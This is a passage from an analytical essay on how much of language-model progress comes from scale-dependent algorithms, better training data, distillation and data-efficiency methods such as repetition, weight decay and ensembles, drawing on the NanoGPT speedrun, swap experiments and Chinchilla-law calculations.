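The main weakness in the reconstruction is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. The lines fit the small runs very well, but we can't tell from that fit whether they stay straight at larger scales.

Small errors in the exponents change the total a lot over that distance. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold, which is still in the paper's abstract. The total is very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it throughout the range the team tested.

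The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs. The team tried some alternatives and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer one, and that a standard technique for preventing overfitting made results worse. But they acknowledge that better settings could still exist. Better settings have already changed the picture for SGD, a simple optimiser that also appears in their experiments. Researchers long believed it was far worse than the usual choice for transformers, until someone found settings that closed most of the gap.

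Earlier research gives some independent support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite work from 2017 that found no difference in exponent between LSTMs and another recurrent design, or between two optimisers. These results are consistent with the view that most changes shift the curve and only a few make it steeper.

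Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They divided improvements into compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. From published results, they estimated that the transformer saved 20- to 50-fold on translation, while rotary encoding and layer normalisation each saved about 1.7-fold. The 50-fold figure is probably too high because it comes from comparing the transformer with an ensemble of older models.

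Their own experiments are less convincing. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for a fixed number of steps, and compared each variant with a baseline:

| Variant | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (compute-dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (compute-independent) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
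| Rotary encoding (compute-independent) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two kinds of attention were harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one. That is consistent with a benefit at greater scale, but neither helped at the sizes tested. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent package fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. This shows that a gain can shrink with scale as well as grow, but with only two sizes, and training that stopped well before the models had finished improving, it's hard to know whether the decline would continue.

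Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two scaling studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the gain kept growing with compute. The two studies disagree about the size of the effect, but if either is right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of the progress than the reconstruction suggests, and researchers found at least one more such method after the transformer.

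### Core methods since the transformer

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides evidence on how far the core methods have improved since GPT-2. Contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible on a fixed dataset, using the same eight chips. The main track started from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

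The contributors achieved the 31-fold gain in less than two years, a rate of more than 6-fold a year. But they started from a 2019 design, and some of their early gains came from adopting methods others had already invented. Spreading the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 gives about 1.6-fold a year, which is a better estimate of how fast the field's methods improved, though it assumes that the starting recipe was about as good as the best one in 2019.

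The speedrun is an especially useful test of data efficiency because it fixes the dataset, the target loss and the approximate size of the model, so contributors can save compute mainly by training on fewer tokens. Most of the speedup seems to have come from doing fewer operations, not from running the chips faster. So at this scale, researchers have found ways for a model to learn more from each token without using better data.

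Progress was uneven, however. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed close to that until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. The gains came from many changes, including a new optimiser called Muon, extra connections between layers, and limits on how far back the model looks early in training. AI systems have also begun to contribute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents beat the human record on a related track by about 2%.

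The result may not carry over to large models. Contributors choose every setting to reach one target loss with one size of model, and some of their tricks probably don't work at other sizes. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Because the model size is fixed, improvements that only help larger models also won't show up in the competition.

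An experiment with published recipes gives a lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using a well-known open recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025. With the data held constant, the 2025 recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than the 2019 one to do equally well on a set of fairly easy benchmarks, an improvement of 1.24-fold a year. They did much less tuning than the speedrunners, and they warn that their runs were too small to show many of the gains. They think much of the research on model design since 2019 was meant to make very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and that a comparison of small models would not measure that benefit.

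Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by adding up the individual improvements. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved efficiency at most about 10-fold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts designs contribute 2- or 3-fold, the smaller changes that Gundlach's team tested contribute less than 1.5-fold, and Byrnes allows another 2-fold for tricks the team didn't cover. An earlier version of the post estimated 3- to 5-fold in total, but Byrnes raised the figure after readers pointed out omissions.

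This is an informal estimate by Byrnes, who says he has never trained a large language model. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team hadn't tested, and suggested that Muon alone gives about a 2-fold gain. A member of the team replied that these techniques came after the period the paper covers. Byrnes also puts four important kinds of progress in separate categories: longer context windows, better data, more efficient use of chips, and training models to reason. Another reader argued that reasoning training belongs with the algorithms, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. That makes sense for measuring how fast required compute has fallen overall, but Byrnes's figure is more useful for the narrower question of how much better models have become at learning from ordinary text.

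### The falling cost of GPT-2

Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. Nanochat scores higher than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests after three hours of training, which costs about $73. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

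This is a fall in dollars, so it includes cheaper chips. Byrnes suggests that the total might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Suggested factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| More efficient use of the hardware | 2.5 |

These factors multiply to 600 only because Byrnes chose them to. Contributions of 10-fold from algorithms and 4-fold from data could fit the total just as well. So the example shows that algorithmic progress could have been modest despite a dramatic fall in cost, but not that it was. It does limit the larger claims, at least for small models, because if hardware became 6 times cheaper, everything else together contributed about 100-fold in seven years, or less than 2-fold a year.

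Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a much higher figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), guessing that progress is now about 4-fold a year. He cites a rate of 1.68-fold a year from a 2020 paper by a team at OpenAI and says that progress has probably sped up a lot since. He also describes AI companies regularly finding "compute multipliers", changes that let them reach the same performance for less money. Most, he says, are about 1.2-fold, some are about 2-fold, and occasionally one is about 10-fold.

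Byrnes finds this hard to believe. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would be more than 16,000-fold, and even on a more cautious reading Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes suspects that some of the claimed gain is counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who also counts the new chips at 60% has already included it. Similarly, if engineers adapt training to a new chip that handles less precise numbers quickly, the saving may be counted as both better software and better hardware.

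Some evidence suggests that this kind of work mostly keeps efficiency from falling as systems grow. A reader of Byrnes's post collected published figures for the share of their chips' theoretical capacity that large training runs achieved. The share was 30% for one system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and about 40% for Meta's Llama models in 2024 and 2025. Better use of chips therefore can't have contributed much more than a 1.5-fold gain over those years.

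But Byrnes may be arguing against a stronger claim than Amodei made. Amodei gives 4-fold as the current rate, not the average since 2018. The essay is also about the cost of reaching a given performance, and it lists new hardware as one way that cost falls. If the 4-fold figure includes chips getting about 30% cheaper each year, the rest is about 3-fold, close to the other estimates. The 4-fold figure may also include better data. Amodei doesn't break it down, and Anthropic's internal measurements aren't public, so the charge of double counting is plausible but unproven.

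### Ho's partial agreement

In the February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, whose 2024 estimate started much of this debate, accepts a good deal of the criticism. Ho agrees that much of the measured gain probably came from scaling up a few inventions, and that earlier estimates were misleading because they ignored this. The equations fitted for those estimates assumed this scaling effect didn't exist, and the lines drawn through the cheapest models have too few points to detect it. Ho finds the idea intuitive, since researchers already had evidence that some designs scale better than others.

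Ho doesn't think the matter is settled. The evidence comes mostly from one paper, and Ho describes its projection across five orders of magnitude as heroic. How gains depend on scale might change at larger scales, and only larger experiments could reveal that. The reconstructed rate is also well below Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, though the two aren't directly comparable. Ho's figure includes post-training and applies to recent models, while the reconstruction covers only pre-training and stops in 2023.

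Recent progress is the hardest to explain by scale. Ho points out that models became considerably more capable in the year before the article, although training compute grew little. An old invention whose advantage grows with compute can't explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

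## How much of the gain comes from better training data

A model may need fewer training tokens than its predecessor because its learning method is better or because its training data is better. The difference matters most when a developer moves to a new subject. A better learning method should help there too, but a better dataset helps mainly with the subjects it covers, so someone has to assemble another one for the new subject.

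A swap experiment can separate the two. Researchers take an old and a new training method and an old and a new dataset, then train a model on each of the four combinations with the same compute:

| | Old dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | Baseline | Gain from data |
| New method | Gain from method | Joint gain |

All four models have to be scored on the same test. Comparing each model's loss on text from its own dataset wouldn't work, because some text is easier to predict.

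Programs that filter web pages and techniques for generating artificial text are both algorithms, so a developer could reasonably call either one algorithmic progress. In the swap experiment, their benefit counts as data because it stays in the dataset and passes to anyone who trains on it, whatever training method they use.

### The case that most progress is data progress

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, proposed a swap of this kind in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and bet that most of the gain would come from the datasets. Forecasters often divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. Millidge thinks better data accounts for a large part of that remainder.

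The main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. According to Millidge, the two have practically identical designs and training set-ups, yet Qwen3 is so much better that matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores, and to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure material that tests don't cover, such as forum posts from 2008.

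Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger than Llama 2's, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better text from the effect of more text. Millidge still gives algorithms some role, crediting reinforcement learning with a large effect and noting that developers had begun to make bigger changes to their models' designs by 2025.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. He argues that AI companies have instead widened the range of examples, so that more of the tasks people care about resemble something in the training data. As evidence, he points to how much work companies commission from human experts and to how rivals catch up with the leaders within months. Rivals can copy data through a public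 model's answers, he argues, but not training tricks. This is suggestive, though training tricks can also spread through published research and staff who change employers.

### Swapping datasets and filtering text

In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han pre-trained models on every combination of their recipes from 2019 to 2025 and a public dataset from each of those years. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a classifier predicts will improve a model.

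At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. The newer recipe reduced it 3.7-fold in total.

If the two savings multiplied, they would come to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair saved only about 15-fold. Crediting data with its full 12-fold leaves about 1.25-fold for the recipe, while crediting the recipe with its full 3.7-fold leaves about 4-fold for data. Data accounts for more of the gain either way, but only slightly more in the second case.

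The result also depends on the test, which is mostly multiple-choice. The Pile, a dataset that mixes 22 sources including scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with questions in ordinary English prose. The ranking might reverse on a coding test.

They also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, because junk crowds out useful material in a small model, while a large one has the capacity to absorb both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer with a lot of compute would have to repeat dozens of times. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which used up to a thousand times their compute, still found substantial gains from selecting web pages that resembled the questions in a set of benchmarks. On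 one large pool of text, its models needed 4.7 times less compute to match models trained on unfiltered text, and 1.8 times less to match models trained on an existing, well-filtered dataset. This implies that the existing filter had already cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6. The advantage of the new selection method held from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP.

### Better text or less repetition

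Attempts to reproduce GPT-2 give a different result. Karpathy, whose nanochat project matched GPT-2 for $73, had earlier retrained versions of GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. OpenAI probably trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion to match its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. He needed fewer than 10 billion to match the smallest GPT-2, a reduction of about 10-fold.

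Better text accounts for only part of the saving. OpenAI had a small dataset and probably went through it about ten times, while the reproductions mostly used each page once. OpenAI also chose a poor balance between model size and amount of text. In an analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a member of Gundlach's team concludes from these differences that how developers used their data mattered more than its quality. With a larger dataset of the same quality and less repetition, OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently. The analysis attributes perhaps a 2- to 4-fold gain to data quality at a fixed dataset size.

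The answer depends on whether repeated tokens are counted. If GPT-2 made ten passes over its training data, it saw only about 10 billion tokens of distinct text. Karpathy's version of the largest model processed less than a third as many tokens in total, but may have seen up to three times as much distinct text. So it saved compute, but didn't necessarily need a smaller dataset. OpenAI didn't publish the number of passes, so it's uncertain how much of the saving comes from avoiding repetition.

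Repetition can't explain much of the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found, though. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^19 FLOP run uses roughly 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repeating any text. The gap between their figure and the 2- to 4-fold estimate probably has more to do with how closely the new data matches each test. The speedrun analysis notes that its own numbers could have the same problem if FineWeb-Edu is unusually similar to HellaSwag rather than better in general.

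### Why benchmarks reward targeted data

Loss on general text measures how well a model predicts everything in it, including advertisements, spam and arguments, while a benchmark tests only a narrow set of skills. If a developer replaces forum chatter in the training data with textbook explanations, the model will get worse at predicting chatter and better at answering exam questions, so only its benchmark score will clearly improve.

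*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested when selecting training data brings a lasting benefit. The paper distinguishes acceleration (reaching the same performance with less data) from advancement (reaching better final performance). Its theory predicts that selection can bring advancement only if the original training data differs from what the test measures. If the two already match, selection can at most speed up learning, and its benefit should fade as training continues.

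They first trained models with 160 million parameters on seven kinds of text and tested them on an even mix of all seven, so an even training mix already matched the test. One method for choosing better proportions was ahead by 3.5 points of perplexity partway through, but the lead vanished. The five methods they tried ended with perplexities between 19.66 and 20.17, compared with 19.71 for the even mix.

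The next experiment removed general web pages from training and used them as the test. This time every method lowered perplexity, from 49.2 to between 40 and 41, and the advantage lasted to the end of training. The methods had shifted training towards another web collection that resembled the removed pages.

Their experiment on mathematics is the most striking. They took a model with 1.1 billion parameters and a pool of 5 billion tokens from mathematical web pages, and kept 60% of the pool:

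| Training text | Average score on eight mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| The whole pool | 17.2 |
| A random 60% | 16.4 |
| Best selection, aimed at more pages like those in the pool | 17.5 |
| Best selection, aimed at collections of maths problems | 31.3 |

The gain came entirely from selecting training examples for a known type of question. Three methods that selected informative or high-quality examples without such a target did worse than random selection. The model was the same in every row and the last row used less text than the first, so someone who looked only at tokens and scores would infer a large gain in data efficiency.

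These are small models, but the pattern suggests that "high-quality" data often means data similar to the test. Training on such data is useful if the test measures something people need, but it can make a model worse at other tasks. In the 2025 study of matching data to benchmarks, models trained on text chosen for one benchmark did very well on it but often did worse on others. Avoiding this required choosing text for all the benchmarks together.

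Gundlach and colleagues allowed only a 3-fold gain for better datasets in their reconstruction of progress up to 2023. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this is weak evidence of how much data contributes to useful abilities, because both the reconstruction and the trend it explains rely on loss rather than benchmarks. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes likewise expects better data to improve benchmark results and applications rather than perplexity.

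Pre-training loss doesn't capture later training, because it measures the raw model before reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks.

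Targeted training data can lower even a model's loss if the loss is measured on specialised text. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better learning methods, larger models, and more and better code in the training data could all contribute to the faster fall, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

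### Synthetic text and the cost of the teacher

Developers can use models to write some of their training text. A model can rephrase a page of facts in several ways, turn it into exercises, or write worked solutions to problems. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from synthetic textbook-like material, as evidence of how much small models can improve without more compute.

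In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on a stronger "teacher" model's answers or on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text alone because they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, is an early example. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. Taken at face value, that is a more than 30-fold reduction in training compute.

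But DistilBERT took so little compute to train only because Google had already trained BERT. If BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took another 3, for a total of 103. If ten students shared one teacher, the total would be 130 units, or 13 per student. Distillation therefore saves a lot of compute for someone who already has the teacher, and less when many students share the compute used to train it. Someone who has to train a teacher to get one student uses more compute than training the teacher alone would take.

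Running the teacher also takes compute. Training a student with N_S parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N_S × D operations. If a teacher with N_T parameters processes the same tokens once, without learning from them, that takes about 2 × N_T × D. The ratio is

teacher's compute / student's compute = N_T / (3 × N_S)

Once the teacher is more than three times the student's size, running it takes more compute than training the student. A 70-billion-parameter teacher would use more than three times as much compute preparing the text as a 7-billion-parameter student would learning from it. The developer can store the teacher's output and reuse it, which spreads that compute over several uses, but standard estimates of training compute usually count only the student.

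The same problem affects measurements of data efficiency. A student model may need relatively few tokens because its teacher has already condensed what it learned from trillions of other tokens. Leaving the teacher's training data out of the count makes the student look much more data-efficient than it is.

The student's training compute alone is the relevant total for someone who wants to copy an existing ability with less compute. A measure of how well the field can train models from scratch should also include the teacher's compute. Anson Ho adds in a note to the Epoch AI article that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to match a model trained with that much, but it doesn't let a developer build a more capable model with the same 10^25 FLOP.

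Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, but isn't convinced they account for the whole trend. Some estimates of how fast compute requirements are falling, including the main one in *Rosetta Stone*, exclude known distilled models and still show a rapid decline.

Distillation is easier to connect with the falling cost of running models. Byrnes suggests it is the main reason that the cost of an answer of a given quality has fallen about 3-fold a year. As the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small models, which can then perform as well as larger models used to.

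### Expert demonstrations and practice environments

For many professional tasks, the web has few good examples, so AI companies pay people to make them. Patel describes job advertisements seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. The experts produce examples, explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. According to Patel, each skill requires at least hundreds of experts.

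Companies also commission environments, which are software where a model can practise and be scored automatically. Millidge describes pixel-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with simulated browsers and file systems.

Supplying training data has become a large business. Millidge put the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from the big AI companies. Ho's February 2026 article puts data-related spending, including environments, at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Byrnes argues that companies wouldn't spend this much if the data didn't improve their best models. That is reasonable, but we can't infer from the spending how much compute the data replaces. Companies still spend considerably more on compute.

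Patel regards reinforcement learning on these tasks as another way of making data. The model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. If its chance per attempt is 1 in a million, that figure falls to about 0.1%, and the model will almost always have nothing to learn from. Expert demonstrations help by raising the model's initial chance of success.

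It is hard to say whether the gains from reinforcement learning with checkable answers come from better algorithms or better data. Millidge calls the switch to this method the main algorithmic improvement of recent years, but adds that it depends heavily on the tasks. It also needed models that were already good enough to succeed occasionally, which Millidge attributes partly to better earlier data. Patel and Han studied only pre-training, so their split doesn't cover this stage, although they think many of the gains of the last two years came from it.

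A lot depends on whether practice on one task improves performance on others. Patel describes current models as a patchwork of carefully made examples. If that's right, developers must keep paying for each new skill. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in a conversation with Patel in August 2026. Greenblatt expects more transfer between tasks, and says current models seem fairly good at research in general and extremely good at some parts of it, rather than narrowly specialised.

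Millidge's own view is somewhere between these. The 2025 essay treats the need for so much expert work as a sign that models lack a core ability to learn, and as a reason to expect artificial general intelligence somewhat later. In a September 2026 discussion, published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge said that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice. Millidge also thought models were unlikely to stay good only at what people put into a benchmark or an environment.

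## How much more a model can learn from a fixed body of text

The strictest test of data efficiency keeps the training text fixed and changes only the method, so any improvement comes from learning more from the same text rather than from choosing better text. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to do this. Most use extra compute to go over the text more often or to train more and larger models.

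### Reading the text more than once

The simplest way to get more from a fixed body of text is to train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same number of fresh tokens. After that, the benefit of repetition fell quickly. By this rule, a developer who trains four times on 25 billion tokens could get almost as good a model as one who trains once on 100 billion, using about the same compute.

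Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They first trained models of the same size on different amounts of fresh text to see how loss fell as the amount grew. They then used those results to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each model trained on repeated text. For example, if two passes over 100 million tokens gave the same loss as one pass over 190 million, the 100 million tokens in the second pass were worth 90 million fresh ones, or 0.9 each.

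In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. When models were trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. So four epochs is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a small model trained for a long time can benefit from more.

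Too much repetition causes overfitting, in which the model memorises details peculiar to its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Larger models have more capacity to memorise, so they overfit sooner. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, while one with 2 billion reached it after about 4.

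The order of repetition also matters. Training on each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. By comparison, the paper's formula predicts that using four ordinary epochs instead of fresh text raises the loss by about 0.01. These experiments did not use weight decay, a standard safeguard against overfitting, so they probably understate how much repetition a model can tolerate.

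### The limit on what model size can save

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, larger models need less text to reach the same loss, but even an infinitely large model would save only a limited amount, which we can calculate from the law.

Write a for the exponent on model size and b for the exponent on data. Start with a compute-optimal model, whose developer has split a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens in the best way. Making the model 1% larger would then mean training it on about 1% less text. That would cut the size penalty, A/N^a, by about a percent of itself and raise the data penalty, B/D^b, by about b percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

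a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the total avoidable loss is

(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Now make the model infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow until it equals the whole of the original avoidable loss. If D′ is the amount of text the model now needs,

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The text needed falls by a factor of about 8.5 with the exponents DeepMind originally published (a = 0.34 and b = 0.28), and by a factor of 7.1 with the refitted exponents. Qin and colleagues fitted the law to their own models and got quite different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, but these also give a factor of 8.5.

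Getting close to the limit takes a lot of compute. With the refitted exponents, the trade-off looks like this:

| Model size, compared with the compute-optimal model | Text needed for the same loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times more |
| 100 times larger | 5.3 times less | 19 times more |
| 1,000 times larger | 6.3 times less | 160 times more |
| Infinitely large | 7.1 times less | Unlimited |

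The calculation assumes that a larger model never does worse on the same text, which is false under ordinary training. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and found that one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they chose the best number of epochs for each.

It also assumes that the penalties for limited model size and limited text are independent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of five sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. Extra text lowered the loss more for larger models, whereas if the penalties were independent, it would have lowered the loss by the same amount at every size.

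So 8.5 is only a rough estimate of what model size alone can save. A better learning method would change B and b, so 8.5 isn't a limit on data efficiency in general.

### Weight decay and ensembles

Kim and colleagues found ways to use much larger models without overfitting. Their baseline for 200 million tokens had the best combination of model size and number of epochs under ordinary settings and reached a loss of 3.75.

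They first increased the weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero, so the model retains patterns that recur throughout the text and tends to lose details that appear only once. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, but the largest models in these experiments needed 3.2. Once they had made that change and retuned the number of epochs and the size of the training steps for each model, loss kept falling as the models grew. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal size for that amount of text. The curve fitted to these results levels off at a loss of 3.43.

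They then trained several models on the same text instead of one larger model. The models in this ensemble start with different random parameters and read the text in different orders. To predict the next token, each model gives every possible token a score, and the ensemble averages the scores. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Doubling the number of epochs and halving the weight decay, so that each model overfitted a little, improved larger ensembles, possibly because the models then learn different features of the text.

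Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked out mathematically why averaging delays overfitting. In a simplified setting, they split the error of a model into two parts. All the models in an ensemble share one part, because they learned from the same text, while the rest varies from model to model. Averaging E models gives

ensemble error = shared error + varying error / E

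Only the error that varies between models keeps growing late in training, so an ensemble can train for longer before it gets worse. Adding models never removes the error they share. The team also trained real language models on 100 million tokens. For the same compute, an ensemble of four had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model of twice the width.

Kim and colleagues converted their losses into data efficiency by estimating how much text the baseline would need to match each method:

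| Method, using 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Text the baseline would need |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 | not reported |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

Nobody has trained the models in the last row. The team estimated their loss by extending one set of curves to an unlimited number of models, then extending another curve through the results to unlimited model size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text, compared with 2.09 times for a single model of that size.

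The training settings imply that the five-model ensemble used roughly 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP in total, with about 16 epochs for each model. That is about 11,000 times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass over the same text. The baseline also uses far more compute than such a pass, so the ensemble doesn't account for all of the extra compute.

Running the finished ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but distillation can reduce the amount. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text without a prompt, then trained a single new model on a mixture of this text and the original text. The new model had 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's total, and kept 83% of the improvement in loss. Training still requires enough compute to train all eight models, generate the text and train the new model.

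### Continued training on mathematics

The largest figure in the paper, 17.5-fold, comes from a different kind of experiment. The team took Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already trained on general text, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens using another team's settings.

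The amount of compute was more reasonable here. Eight models together read 32 billion tokens per epoch, so two epochs would take nearly as much training compute as one pass over 73 billion tokens.

But 17.5-fold probably overstates the gain from ensembles. With the other team's settings, training on 4 billion tokens gave a score of 30.6%. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised this to 34.5%, without any repetition or extra models. The model trained on the full collection didn't use smaller batches, and it might have scored higher with them. The 17.5-fold figure also excludes the text Llama was trained on earlier, so it measures how efficiently a trained model learns one more subject.

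### The Slowrun and other methods

The research group Q Labs turned this problem into a public competition, the NanoGPT Slowrun. Unlike in the speedrun, entrants can use as much time and compute as they like. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. Q Labs put the gain in data efficiency at 2.4-fold at first, then 5.5-fold, then 10-fold by March 2026. A 10-fold gain means that an entry trained on 100 million tokens does as well as the comparison method would with 1 billion.

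These ratios depend heavily on the comparison method, so we can't conclude that the Slowrun has exceeded the 5.17-fold saving. The baseline for the 5.17-fold figure already used the best number of epochs and model size. Against a weaker baseline, the same methods would appear to save more text.

Xu and colleagues show how a weak baseline can mislead. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in blanks, get more out of a small body of text than models that predict the next token. With ordinary weight decay on 100 million tokens, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the next-token model's to 3.42. Loss is slightly overestimated for diffusion models, so the two are about equal, and most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from poor settings for the next-token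 model.

Filling in blanks seems to help a little when added to ordinary training. Xu and colleagues hid random input tokens and trained the model to predict the next token from both the masked and the complete text. When combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. The model has to process each passage twice, so each training step takes roughly twice the compute.

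### Whether the savings last at larger scale

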